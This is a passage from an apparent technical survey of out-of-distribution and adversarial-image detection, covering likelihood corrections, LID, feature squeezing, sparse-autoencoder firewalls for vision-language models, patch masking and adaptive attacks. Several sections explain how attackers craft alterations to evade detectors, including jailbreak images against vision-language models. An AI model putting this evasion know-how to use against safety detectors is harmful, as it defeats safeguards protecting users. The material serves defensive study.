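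Suppose a digit has a log-likelihood of −100 under the main model and −104 under the background model, while a boot has −300 and −350. The main model gives the digit a higher likelihood than the boot. But its log-likelihood exceeds the background model's by only 4 for the digit, compared with 50 for the boot, so by this comparison the digit is more likely to be unfamiliar.

The correction raised the AUROC from 9.5% to 93% for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, and from 9% to 99% for distinguishing clothing from digits. Ren and colleagues tuned the settings on other unfamiliar images, such as greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, rather than on the test sets.

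Serrà and colleagues use an ordinary image compressor instead of a second network. If L(x) is the compressed size in bits per dimension, their score is

score(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D − L(x)

where D is again the number of pixel values. An image is suspicious if the model does not compress it much better than a general-purpose program does. This is also a likelihood ratio, because a compressor implicitly gives higher probability to images with shorter files. The table shows AUROC in percent for models trained on CIFAR-10.

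| Test images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 8.3 | 95.0 | 8.3 | 92.9 |
| Traffic signs | 60.9 | 93.1 | 59.9 | 87.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 | 71.6 | 64.2 | 58.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2 | 73.6 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| Held-out CIFAR-10 | 56.4 | 61.8 | 50.6 | 51.4 |

The correction works well for house numbers and traffic signs but much less well for everyday photographs of new classes. Even Glow's 73.6% for CIFAR-100 overstates how well it detects new classes, because Serrà and colleagues used the training images as the familiar examples. The last row shows that new photographs of the *same* ten classes had an AUROC of 61.8% against those training images, so part of the CIFAR-100 score reflects only that the model had not trained on the particular images.

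A correction can also worsen detection where it previously worked well. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares several corrections on a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST. The compression-based score raised the AUROC for handwritten digits from 17% to 93%, but lowered it from 100% to 51% for scenes and to 49% for noise. The likelihood ratio also improved detection of digits, but lowered the AUROC for house numbers from nearly 100% to 55%. *Likelihood regret*, which measures how much an image's likelihood rises after refitting part of the VAE to that image, did better. The version that refits the encoder kept its AUROC above 96% on all eight test sets.

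### Typicality

The Gaussian example suggests flagging images whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose a test of this kind. If H is the average of −log p(x) over familiar images, a batch of N images is *typical* when

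| −[log p(x_1) + … + log p(x_N)] / N − H | ≤ ε

where ε sets the tolerance. In the Gaussian example, the centre fails this test because its density is far too high. House numbers fail it for the same reason under a CIFAR-10 model, and Nalisnick and colleagues report success on several of the difficult pairs.

Averaging over a batch makes a small but consistent difference in likelihood easier to detect. But a batch is useful only if its images come from the same source, and a system monitoring a camera usually has to judge one image at a time. The test is also of little use when unfamiliar images have nearly the same likelihoods as familiar ones, as CIFAR-100 images do under a model trained on CIFAR-10.

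Whether a point is typical also depends on what one measures. Li and colleagues point out that the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian is extremely atypical when judged by distance from the origin, but perfectly typical when judged by the average of its coordinates, which is zero. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 lies 55.4 from the origin, about as far as a typical draw, but its average coordinate is 55 standard deviations too high.

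*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes likelihood ratios, complexity corrections and typicality tests for reducing a model to one or a few numbers. Its method compares likelihoods from many points inside the model, but it too works on batches of images rather than single images.

### Reconstruction with diffusion models

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from images and can generate new ones by starting from pure noise. To use it as a detector, an operator adds noise to an image, runs the model to remove it, and measures how much the result differs from the original. A model trained only on familiar images should restore them well and make larger errors on others. If the operator adds too little noise, enough of the image remains visible for the model to restore unfamiliar images too, while too much noise hides the details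 needed to restore familiar ones.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on a Diffusion Transformer, a large image generator trained on ImageNet. It often restored pictures from the Textures collection accurately, even though it had not been trained on them. They also tried scoring images by the model's training loss, which approximates a bound on the likelihood. This score failed badly on Textures but did reasonably well on iNaturalist's plants and animals. Li and colleagues conclude that diffusion models, like flows, rely heavily on local pixel patterns. This would explain the result, since a model can continue stripes without identifying the object.

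Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) confirm in *DUO* that a diffusion model can reconstruct unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones, or better. They combine the reconstruction error with a measure of how sensitive the network's internal features are as it removes noise, and report an average AUROC about six points above the strongest competing methods. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) describes a newer group of methods that use the process of adding noise instead of reconstruction.

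Unlike a single likelihood, reconstruction errors can show where an image is unusual. In *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging*, generative models located the anomalies that had caused a program for outlining the liver to fail.

### Why the density of familiar images is not enough

Even a perfect p(x) would describe only the familiar images. If q(x) is the density of unfamiliar images and π is their share of the images that arrive, Bayes' rule gives

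P(unfamiliar | x) = π q(x) / [π q(x) + (1 − π) p(x)]

Suppose half of the images are unfamiliar, and let p(x) and q(x) be the likelihoods of image x under the familiar and unfamiliar distributions. Image A has p = 0.10 and q = 0.20, and image B has p = 0.01 and q = 0.001. A is ten times as likely as B under the familiar distribution, but the chance that it is unfamiliar is 67%, compared with 9% for B. This chance depends on the ratio q(x)/p(x), and p(x) alone gives the same ranking only if q(x) is constant. If q(x) were constant, unfamiliar images would look like random noise, which was the only case in Serrà and colleagues' tests that the plain likelihood handled perfectly.

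Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, add that density depends on how the data are encoded. Suppose an image's brightness b is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so every value has density 1. If a camera stores b² instead, the density becomes 1/(2b), which is 5 for a dark image with b = 0.1 and 0.56 for a bright one with b = 0.9. The bright image now has one-ninth the density of the dark one and so looks more unusual, although the stored number contains the same information. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable reversible change of format can produce almost any ranking of images by density. This rules out a general guarantee that density will identify anomalies, but it does not make pixel densities useless, because the formats in the proof are artificial.

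The ratio q(x)/p(x) avoids this problem because a change of format multiplies both densities by the same factor. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, therefore call the likelihood ratio a principled method rather than just a fix. However, using it requires guessing q(x). Ren and colleagues in effect guess that unfamiliar images resemble corrupted familiar ones, while Serrà and colleagues in effect guess that they resemble images that compress well.

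Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that for practically any score, some other distribution of images produces exactly the same distribution of scores as the familiar images, so the detector does no better than chance at telling the two apart. For example, if 1,000 familiar images have equal density, a detector that scores images by density will not notice a source that repeats only ten of them. This failure is less alarming than it sounds, because each of those ten images is familiar, but a claim about detecting unfamiliar images still has to specify which ones.

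The two theoretical papers disagree about why models trained on CIFAR-10 assign high densities to images of house numbers. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath blame inaccurate models. They argue that the CIFAR-10 distribution would not be expected to produce a house number, so a perfect model would give one zero density. Le Lan and Dinh argue that even slight random noise in the pixels makes every image possible under both the CIFAR-10 and house-number distributions, so the densities are never zero.

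Experiments do not suggest that ordinary improvements in density modelling will solve the problem. In Li and colleagues' tests, the cruder covariance matrix that improved the Mahalanobis distance also made the underlying Gaussian model fit familiar images less well. Li and colleagues also trained normalizing flows of different sizes on photographs of faces and used CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar data. Detection first improved as the flows fitted the faces better, then got worse. Similarly, *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained Glow models mostly outperformed fully trained ones.

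In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, an incorrect density model detects unfamiliar values better than the correct one. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. The correct model flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 86%. A model wrongly centred far to the left flags the largest values and has an AUROC of 92%, the best possible result, because larger values are more likely to be unfamiliar here. But if the unfamiliar values were centred on −2, the same wrong model would have an AUROC of only 8%.

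The model may also describe the data in more detail than the detector needs. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dogs and 10 breeds of cats. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a model of breeds rates every dog as far more suspicious than any cat. A model that only distinguishes dogs from cats would work better for detecting other animals. A model of individual pixels is much more detailed than either of these.

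## Traces that adversarial alterations leave

An adversarial image usually starts as a familiar photograph, so its subject, colours and camera don't show that it was altered. A detector has to find the alteration itself, which is small but far from random.

Suppose a network's evidence for "bicycle" were a weighted sum of an image's 3,072 pixel values, with every weight equal to 1 or −1, and an attacker could change each value by 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. Raising the values with weight 1 and lowering those with weight −1 would add 2 to the sum for each value, or 6,144 in total. If the direction of each change were random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the sum would typically move by about 2 × √3072, or 111. The crafted change moves the sum about 55 times as far as random noise of the same strength because the direction of each change matches the sign of its weight. Real networks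 are more complicated, but attacks exploit the same effect.

An adversarial alteration may roughen smooth areas of an image, produce features that ordinary photographs do not, or lead to a wrong answer that is less stable than a right one. The attacker needs only the wrong answer, and these traces are by-products of how a particular attack searches for it. A detector that works against one attack may therefore miss another.

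A few attacks appear in most tests. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) takes a single step, changing every pixel value by the same amount in whichever direction raises the network's error. The *basic iterative method* (BIM) and *projected gradient descent* (PGD) take many smaller steps and keep the total change to each value within a limit. The *Carlini–Wagner attack* (C&W) searches for the smallest change that makes the network favor a wrong answer by a margin the attacker can set.

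### Roughness and frequency

A *noise residual* is what remains after subtracting a smoothed copy of an image from the original. In a simple version, a pixel's residual is its value minus the average of its two neighbours. Suppose a strip of sky has the values 100, 102, 104, 106 and 108. Each of the three inner pixels equals the average of its neighbours, so its residual is 0. An attack that changes the five values by +2, −2, +2, +2 and −2 produces 102, 100, 106, 108 and 106. The residuals are now −4, 2 and 2, although no pixel changed by more than 2.

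The subtraction removes most of the scene, which makes a faint pattern easier to measure. An operator can then compute co-occurrence counts or local binary patterns on the residual instead of the photograph. But sensor noise, grass and JPEG compression also leave strong residuals. The method therefore works best when the attack covers smooth areas and all the clean images come from the same camera and file format.

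A *Fourier transform* also shows this roughness. It rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness across the whole picture to stripes one pixel wide. A wave's energy is its squared strength, and in most photographs the slow waves hold nearly all the energy. For example, a row with the values 90, 100, 110 and 100 contains one slow wave around its average and nothing at the finest frequency. Changing the values by +2, −2, +2 and −2 puts about 7% of the waves' energy at the finest frequency.

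*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines 51 such measures. Nine describe the spectrum, including the shares of energy at low, middle and high frequencies. Another 39 describe how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel and in which directions. The last three are the density of edges, the response to striped filters of several widths and angles, and the image's distance from a set of clean images. A small classifier, trained on clean and altered images, uses these measures to decide whether an image has been altered. It doesn't use the network under attack, so it can work in front of any model.

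Half the images in each test set were clean and half were altered. When the training and test images came from the same attack, accuracy ranged from 97.8% to 99.85%, depending on the attack and the type of classifier. When the attacks differed, the best classifier, a collection of decision trees, averaged 95.2%. The worst result was 86.2%, for a small neural network trained on C&W images and tested on DAmageNet, a ready-made set of altered ImageNet images.

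That neural network still had an AUROC of 99.2% on DAmageNet, so it ranked nearly all the altered images as more suspicious than the clean ones. Most of its errors came from a badly placed threshold. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC on a new attack even when it performs much worse at the threshold its operator has set.

FeatureLens also had some success detecting pictures altered to make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests. Its accuracy was 98.2% when the attack could change pixels without limit, but 86.8% when it could change each pixel value by at most 16 levels. Weaker alterations disturb the image statistics less, so attacks that stay within a few levels would presumably be even harder to detect.

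Yang, Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that a straight boundary can separate altered images from clean ones. But they construct the boundary from one clean image and its altered copy, and a straight boundary can always separate two different points. A detector needs one boundary for all images, and it never receives the clean copy. The case for FeatureLens therefore depends on its experiments, in which the attacks targeted other models rather than the detector. An operator would also have to check how often the detector flags sharpened, grainy or recompressed photographs, since sharpening, grain and recompression change many of the same 51 numbers.

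### Local intrinsic dimensionality

An alteration that barely shows in the pixels can greatly change a network's features, because the attack is designed to change what the network computes. One way to look for unusual features is to measure how an image's neighbours are spread around it.

*Local intrinsic dimensionality* (LID) measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points lie evenly on a flat sheet, doubling the radius around one of them takes in four times as many neighbours. In a solid block, it takes in eight times as many. The growth factor is 2 to the power of the dimension, so it reveals the dimension even when nobody knows the shape of the data. If F(r) is the share of images within distance r of an image, and F′(r) is the rate at which that share grows, then

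LID(r) = r × F′(r) / F(r)

The LID at the image is the limit of this number as r shrinks to zero. For the flat sheet, F(r) is proportional to r², so the formula gives 2.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate it from the distances r_1 to r_k between an image's features and those of its k nearest clean neighbours:

LID(x) = −k / [log(r_1/r_k) + log(r_2/r_k) + … + log(r_k/r_k)]

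With neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the LID estimate is 1.7. Multiplying all the distances by ten would not change it, because the formula uses only their ratios. LID therefore differs from the nearest-neighbour score, which measures how far away the neighbours are. Ma and colleagues show two points that have the same number of neighbours nearby and the same average distance to them, but LIDs of 1.53 and 4.36.

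They expect altered images to have a high LID. In their account, clean images lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. An attack can change every pixel, so it is likely to push the image slightly off this surface. Suppose the surface is flat and the attack moves the image in the example 3 units away at right angles to it. The four distances become √10, √13, √18 and 5 by Pythagoras' theorem, and the LID rises from 1.7 to 4.2. The move adds the same amount to every squared distance, so the neighbours end up almost equally far away, as they usually are in spaces with many dimensions.

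The detector computes an image's local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at each layer of the network, using the image's neighbours in a random batch of 100 clean images. A simple classifier then combines the LID values. Ma and colleagues trained it on clean images, altered images, and images with random noise as strong as the alteration. They labelled the noisy images as harmless so that the classifier could not succeed just by detecting noise.

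On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 98.9% for C&W images but only 82.4% for a one-step attack similar to FGSM, the simplest of the five attacks tested. Most of the evidence came from the late layers. The signal carried over fairly well from one attack to another on the same network. A detector trained only on the one-step attack had an AUROC of 93.3% for C&W images and between 82% and 92% for the other three.

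An attacker who can't see inside a model often crafts images on a different one and relies on them to mislead both. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) ineffective at detecting such images on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They also report that the method has limits when attacks aim for different levels of confidence. LID seems to depend on how the attack used the particular network, which is a serious weakness for a commercial system whose internals are secret.

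### Sparse features in a vision-language model

Attacks crafted on other models are also the main danger for vision-language models that answer questions about pictures, because many of these models are commercial. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, an attack detector for a vision-language model.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that converts a list of activations into a much longer list in which nearly all entries are zero, then rebuilds the original from it. In SAEgis, the longer list has 32,768 entries, called features, and only 64 are active at a time. The model divides each image into pieces called *tokens*, and the autoencoder processes each token's activations separately. Ideally, some features respond mainly to the patterns that attacks introduce.

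To find them, SAEgis gives each feature a score for each image:

score = strongest activation × log(1 + number of tokens where the feature is active)

A feature with a peak of 3 scores 3 × log 8, or 6.2, if it is active in seven tokens, and 2.1 if it is active in only one. SAEgis averages each feature's score over a set of altered images, subtracts its average over clean images, and keeps the 256 features with the largest differences. The detector score for a new image is the average number of these features active per token.

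SAEgis sets its threshold so that 2% of a separate set of clean images score above it. Because this requires no altered images, the operator does not have to guess how strong future attacks will be. With only 100 images in this set, however, the threshold depends on the two or three that score highest.

When the test images came from the same dataset and attack as the images used to choose the features, the three-layer version of SAEgis detected about 97% of altered images on average, and about 98% of its alarms were correct. The false-alarm rate rose when the dataset changed. In one test, the features and threshold were chosen using everyday photographs, then applied to 100 clean and 100 altered medical images. The single-layer version caught 92 of the altered images, but only 69% of its alarms were correct, which implies it flagged about 41 clean images instead of the intended 2. The three-layer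 version flagged about 13 clean images.

Clean medical images activate more of the chosen features than everyday photographs do. An operator could restore the 2% rate by recalibrating the threshold on clean medical images, but the higher threshold would let more attacks through.

With features chosen for an older attack, the layer that passes visual information to the language model caught only 35% of images altered by a newer one. The scores of clean and altered images overlapped, so no threshold could have separated them well. The first layer of the image network, which responds to edges and fine texture, caught 91%, and the three layers together caught 99%. These results are good evidence for combining layers, but they cover few kinds of attack. The two newer attacks in the experiments activated almost the same features in the first layer, so testing both adds little beyond testing one.

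Making the features sparse also helps in fewer cases than the overall results suggest. A simpler detector, which compared the model's ordinary activations with the averages for clean and altered images, was about as good on new attacks when it used the same three layers. Sparse features helped mainly on new datasets, where 93% of SAEgis's alarms were correct on average, compared with 71% of the simpler detector's. The autoencoder's reconstruction error hardly differed between clean and altered images.

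All these tests used one vision-language model with about three billion parameters. Using SAEgis with another model requires training a new autoencoder and finding new attack features. The developers trained their autoencoder on 500,000 images. They could find useful attack features with as few as ten altered images, but the method still requires some examples of an attack.

### How stable is the answer?

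Other detectors change the image slightly and check whether the network still assigns the same label. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) explains why this could expose an attack. Every photograph has many nearly identical versions that the network mislabels, but they make up such a small share of all nearby images that random noise almost never produces one. An attack uses the network's gradients to find one. If it stops just past the boundary of the wrong class, random noise can easily move the image back into the correct class.

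An attacker can prevent this by pushing the image deeper into the wrong class. Yu and colleagues therefore add a test for the opposite sign. They attack every incoming image and count the steps needed to change its label. An ordinary photograph needs only a few steps because it lies close to the boundaries with other classes, but an image deep inside the wrong class needs many. Even against an attacker who knew about both tests, the combination detected 49% of altered ImageNet pictures, but also flagged 20% of clean ones.

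Several detectors that Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) review in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* instead flag images whose label changes after unusually few steps, because they assume that an attack stops near the boundary. An altered image can therefore have an unusually low or high step count, depending on how confident the attacker wanted the wrong answer to be. A detector that checks for only one of these will miss attacks that produce the other.

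*Feature squeezing* needs no gradients. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, simplify the image and compare the network's probabilities before and after. One way to simplify it is to store fewer brightness levels. Reducing 256 levels to 32 merges the values in groups of eight, so that, for example, 97 and 101 become the same. Another is *median smoothing*, which replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small window and so removes isolated bright or dark dots. The score is the sum of the absolute changes in probability:

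score(x) = |p_1 − p′_1| + |p_2 − p′_2| + … + |p_K − p′_K|

Here p_k is the probability of class k for the original image, and p′_k is the probability of the same class for the simplified image. The score is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 2 when the model is completely confident in a different class for each image. The table gives invented probabilities for two truck photographs.

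| Image | truck | bus | car | bicycle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 | |
| Clean, simplified | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Altered | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | |
| Altered, simplified | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.60 |

Different simplifications undo different attacks, so Xu and colleagues apply several and keep the highest score. On CIFAR-10 they combined three: reducing the number of brightness levels, median smoothing, and averaging similar patches of the image. They set the threshold at 1.14 so that at most 5% of the clean images used to choose it would score higher. This threshold would flag the altered truck but not the clean one.

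This detector caught 84.5% of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10, but six of the eleven attacks in the test were versions of C&W, of which it caught at least 98%. It caught 55% of BIM images and only 21% of images from FGSM, the crudest attack, which was again among the hardest to detect. A test with fewer C&W attacks would therefore have given a much lower overall rate. C&W is probably easier to detect because it looks for the smallest change that works, which simplifying the image easily undoes. FGSM takes one step of fixed size, and its changes may be too large and widespread to remove.

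Feature squeezing needs no altered images to set its threshold, and it works with any classifier that reports probabilities. But the simplification has to suit the data. Reducing every pixel to black or white caught 90% of attacks on handwritten digits but only 1.3% on CIFAR-10, where it also ruins clean photographs. Xu and colleagues report the combination of methods that did best against their eleven attacks. An operator facing unknown attacks could not choose a combination this way.

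### Response profiles

Feature squeezing uses probabilities that cover only the listed classes. With a model such as CLIP, which compares images with text, a detector can also measure how similar an image is to many other descriptions. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. An attack that changes a picture's classification from "truck" to "bicycle" controls the picture's similarity to the class names, but may affect its similarity to other descriptions in unusual ways.

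The detector summarizes the 70 similarities and a few related measurements in 43 numbers. Of these, 28 describe the strength and spread of the responses within the seven groups of phrases. Others use the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far the strongest groups are from their usual values in clean images. Another set measures how closely the responses to phrases with similar meanings agree. For each pair of neighbouring phrases, the detector squares the difference between the image's two similarities and multiplies it by the strength of the link between the phrases, then adds up the results for all pairs. If "a truck" and "a large vehicle" had a link of strength 1, similarities of 0.28 and 0.27 would add 0.0001 to the total, while similarities of 0.28 and 0.18 would add 0.01.

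Finally, as in feature squeezing, the detector alters the image slightly, by shifting it, blurring it or changing its contrast, and measures how stable the responses are. A small neural network turns the 43 numbers into a score. In one test on CIFAR-10, the summaries of the seven groups alone had an AUROC of 94.7%. Adding the stability measures raised this to 97.8%, more than any other single addition, and the full set reached 98.7%.

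Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested detectors with three image networks on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and STL-10, another collection with ten everyday classes. When they trained and tested a detector on the same attack, the AUROC was between 91.0% and nearly 100%. When they trained detectors only on PGD images and tested them on four other attacks, the AUROC was between 90.1% and 99.8%. The lowest result was for an attack that bends the image slightly instead of adding a pattern. With one network on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for C&W fell from 99.6% to 90.4% when the detector was trained only on PGD images instead of on C&W images.

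The detectors therefore did not learn only PGD's traces. But on at least some of the datasets, two of the four new attacks also take repeated gradient steps within a limit on each pixel, as PGD does, so detecting them is weaker evidence that the detectors would catch an attack with a new design. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also trained a separate detector for each dataset and image network, so the results do not show whether a detector trained for one would work on another.

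The highest class probability, a much simpler score than the response profile, sometimes detected altered images better. On Tiny ImageNet, its AUROC for C&W images was 99.5% with one of the networks, compared with 91.7% for the response profile, even though the profile's detector had trained on C&W. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was only 65.9%, compared with 97.7% for the response profile. The profile is more dependable across datasets, but it takes about 29 milliseconds per image instead of 6, mainly because the model has to process the original and three changed copies.

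Performance fell much further when the attacks were designed to evade the detector as well as mislead the model. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used PGD, C&W and the bending attack to generate new images against each detector. The response profile's average AUROC was 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, compared with more than 98% on both datasets when the same three attacks on the same image network were not designed to evade it. The profile still did better than four detectors that, like GeoDetect, use distances or densities in feature space. The weakest of these was LID, at about 65% on each dataset. Vashagh and Razavi-Far give few details of how the attacks balanced misleading the model against evading the detector, so a stronger attack might lower these numbers further.

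### Testing a batch of images

As with the typicality test, averaging over a batch can reveal a trace that is too weak to identify any single altered image. Suppose a detector's scores on clean images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attack raises the mean to 0.5 without changing the spread. With a threshold that flags 5% of clean images, the detector catches only 13% of altered ones. But the average score of 100 images has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the average for 100 altered images is about five standard deviations above the clean mean. A test that flags 5% of clean batches would catch more than 99.9% of altered batches.

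Comparing averages works only if the attack moves the average. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole distributions. It needs a measure of similarity k, such as

k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²)

for two images described by single numbers a and b. The similarity is 1 for identical numbers and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For a reference batch A of clean images and a new batch B,

MMD² = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

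If the two batches come from the same distribution, images are about as similar to those in the other batch as to those in their own, and the terms nearly cancel. Suppose A contains the values 0 and 0, and B contains −1 and 1, so both batches average 0. Counting each image's similarity to itself, the average similarity is 1 within A, 0.51 within B and 0.37 between them. MMD² is therefore 1 + 0.51 − 0.74 = 0.77. Real tests use many features per image instead of one number, but the calculation is the same.

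To set a threshold, an operator can mix the two batches, divide them at random into two new ones, and compute MMD again. Repeating this many times shows how large MMD tends to be when the batches differ only by chance. If the test raises an alarm whenever the original value is larger than 95% of these values, its false-alarm rate is 5%. The test requires no examples of attacks, and with a suitable similarity measure and large enough batches, it can in principle detect any difference between two distributions.

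That generality is also a weakness, because the alarm does not show how the images differ. A batch of photographs taken in fog would set it off too. The test also depends on the altered images arriving together. If only five of the 100 images in the earlier example were altered, the average would rise by 0.025, a quarter of its standard deviation, and the chance of an alarm would be about 8%, barely above the false-alarm rate. An attacker who needs only one image to get through can hide it among ordinary traffic. Batch tests are more useful for checking a stored dataset or noticing someone who sends many trial images, a pattern the system can also look for in its query history.

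The 51st measure in FeatureLens is an MMD score for a single image. With a batch of one and a similarity measure like the one above, the score depends only on the image's average similarity to the clean reference set. The score is then an ordinary measure of how close the image is to familiar ones, without the benefit of averaging over a batch.

### Patches

An adversarial patch is conspicuous, so the attacker does not have to keep the change to each pixel small. It also evades most of the tests above that rely on small changes to the image. Median smoothing over two or three pixels leaves a sticker 32 pixels wide almost intact, and a patch designed to work from different distances and angles will usually still work after a slight shift or blur. But all of the patch's influence comes from one area of the image, which a detector can look for.

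One sign is an unusual mixture of pixel values. The *entropy* of a small window is

H = −(p_1 log₂ p_1 + p_2 log₂ p_2 + …)

where p_i is the share of the window's pixels with brightness level i. A piece of sky with two equally common levels has an entropy of 1 bit, while a busy pattern with 16 equally common levels has 4 bits. Many patches look like dense, colourful noise and stand out on this measure. Foliage, gravel and printed text can have high entropy as well, however, and an attacker can design a patch with fewer colours. The test assumes a particular style of patch, and its threshold may not suit a new kind of scene.

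A more direct sign of an adversarial patch is its influence on the classifier's output. To measure this, the detector covers one region of the image at a time with a grey square and runs the classifier on each copy. For example, if a sticker on a truck causes the classifier to label the image "bicycle" with 95% confidence, covering the wheels or the sky changes little, but covering the sticker changes the label to "truck". This test does not depend on what the patch looks like, but it can raise false alarms, because a small object in an ordinary photograph may also determine the label by itself. For instance, covering a distant bicycle on an empty road removes the only evidence for "bicycle".

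Masking can also provide a *certified guarantee*, a mathematical proof that no patch within certain limits can defeat the defence. The masks have to be large and numerous enough that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. For an image 224 pixels wide and a patch up to 32 pixels wide (about 2% of the image), a grid of 36 square masks is enough if each is 64 pixels wide and overlaps its neighbours by half its width.

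The simplest certified detector runs the classifier on all 36 masked copies and raises an alarm unless every copy gets the same label. Suppose the classifier labels the truck correctly under every mask before the attacker adds a patch. After the attack, one of the masks hides the whole patch. That copy is identical to a masked copy of the clean photograph, so the classifier still labels it "truck". If any other copy gets a different label, the alarm goes off, so the attacker cannot get a wrong label past the detector, whatever the patch looks like and however much the attacker knows about the defence.

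PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, uses a second round of masks to recover the right label instead of only raising an alarm. If every mask in the first round gives the same label, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority, adds every possible second mask in turn, and returns the differing label if it stays the same under all of them. If no differing label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

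This works for any image that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. If the first mask hides the patch, every second-round answer is correct, so the right label passes. If the first mask leaves the patch visible and the answer is wrong, one of the second masks will hide the patch and restore the right label, so the wrong answer fails. The drawback is that the classifier must recognize objects with two pieces of the image missing, which can cover up to 16% of it with 64-pixel masks.

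Researchers measure the share of labelled test images that meet these conditions and report it as *certified accuracy*. For a new image, the operator doesn't know the true label, so can't check the conditions directly. If a mask hides a small bicycle, or the classifier would have been wrong anyway, the guarantee doesn't apply. The guarantee also covers only the number, size and shape of patches that the masks were built for. A printed patch that is 32 pixels wide at ten metres is about 64 pixels wide at five, and no mask in the grid is likely to line up with it exactly. The guarantee also doesn't cover two patches on opposite sides of the truck, or a faint alteration spread over the whole image.

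The masking argument applies to any dataset and classifier because it uses only the classifier's predictions. The share of images it protects depends on how well the classifier handles images with missing pieces. It also depends on the scene, since a scene with one large truck is much easier to certify than a street full of small objects.

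## When the attacker knows the detector

The masking defences against patches hold however much the attacker knows, because they come with a proof. The other detectors of altered images depend on traces that particular attacks leave. An attacker who knows about such a detector can look for an alteration that makes the classifier give a wrong label while keeping the detector score below the threshold. An *adaptive evaluation* tests a detector against this kind of attacker.

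In an earlier example, a network's evidence for "bicycle" was a sum of 3,072 pixel values with weights of 1 or −1, and an attack that changed every value by 2 raised it by 6,144. Suppose a detector computes a similar sum, and its weights match the network's for three-quarters of the values. The standard attack raises the detector's score by 3,072, so the detector catches it easily. An attacker who knows the detector's weights can instead change only the 768 values where the weights differ and 768 where they match. These changes cancel out in the detector's score but still raise the evidence for "bicycle" by 3,072, which is more than enough if a rise of 500 changes the label.

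This detector would be much harder to evade if all its weights matched the network's, but its score would then rise with any evidence for "bicycle", so it would flag real bicycles too.

### Ten detectors in 2017

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker doesn't know there is a detector. The second knows everything about it, including its parameters. The third knows the type of detector and its training method, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data.

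Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had reported, even against the first attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack (C&W). For example, a detection network that reads the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of images from simple attacks. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of images from the C&W attack and also flagged 28% of clean images.

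The second attacker could evade all ten detectors. The table shows how large an alteration this took on average, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values.

| Detector | Images | Caught when the attack ignores the detector | Change needed with no detector | Change needed to evade the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "altered" class in the classifier | Digits | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
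| Separate detection network | Digits | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Detection network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Random dropout | Digits | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Random dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The dropout detector runs the classifier many times, switches off a different random set of units each time, and flags images whose predictions vary. It still caught 60% of the altered images in Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They traced this failure to how they had written the attacker's goal, which made the search unstable. With a better formulation, 98% of attacks succeeded. Had they stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have looked fairly secure. They still considered it the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken, because evading it on CIFAR-10 took changes five times as large, though people still could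 not see them.

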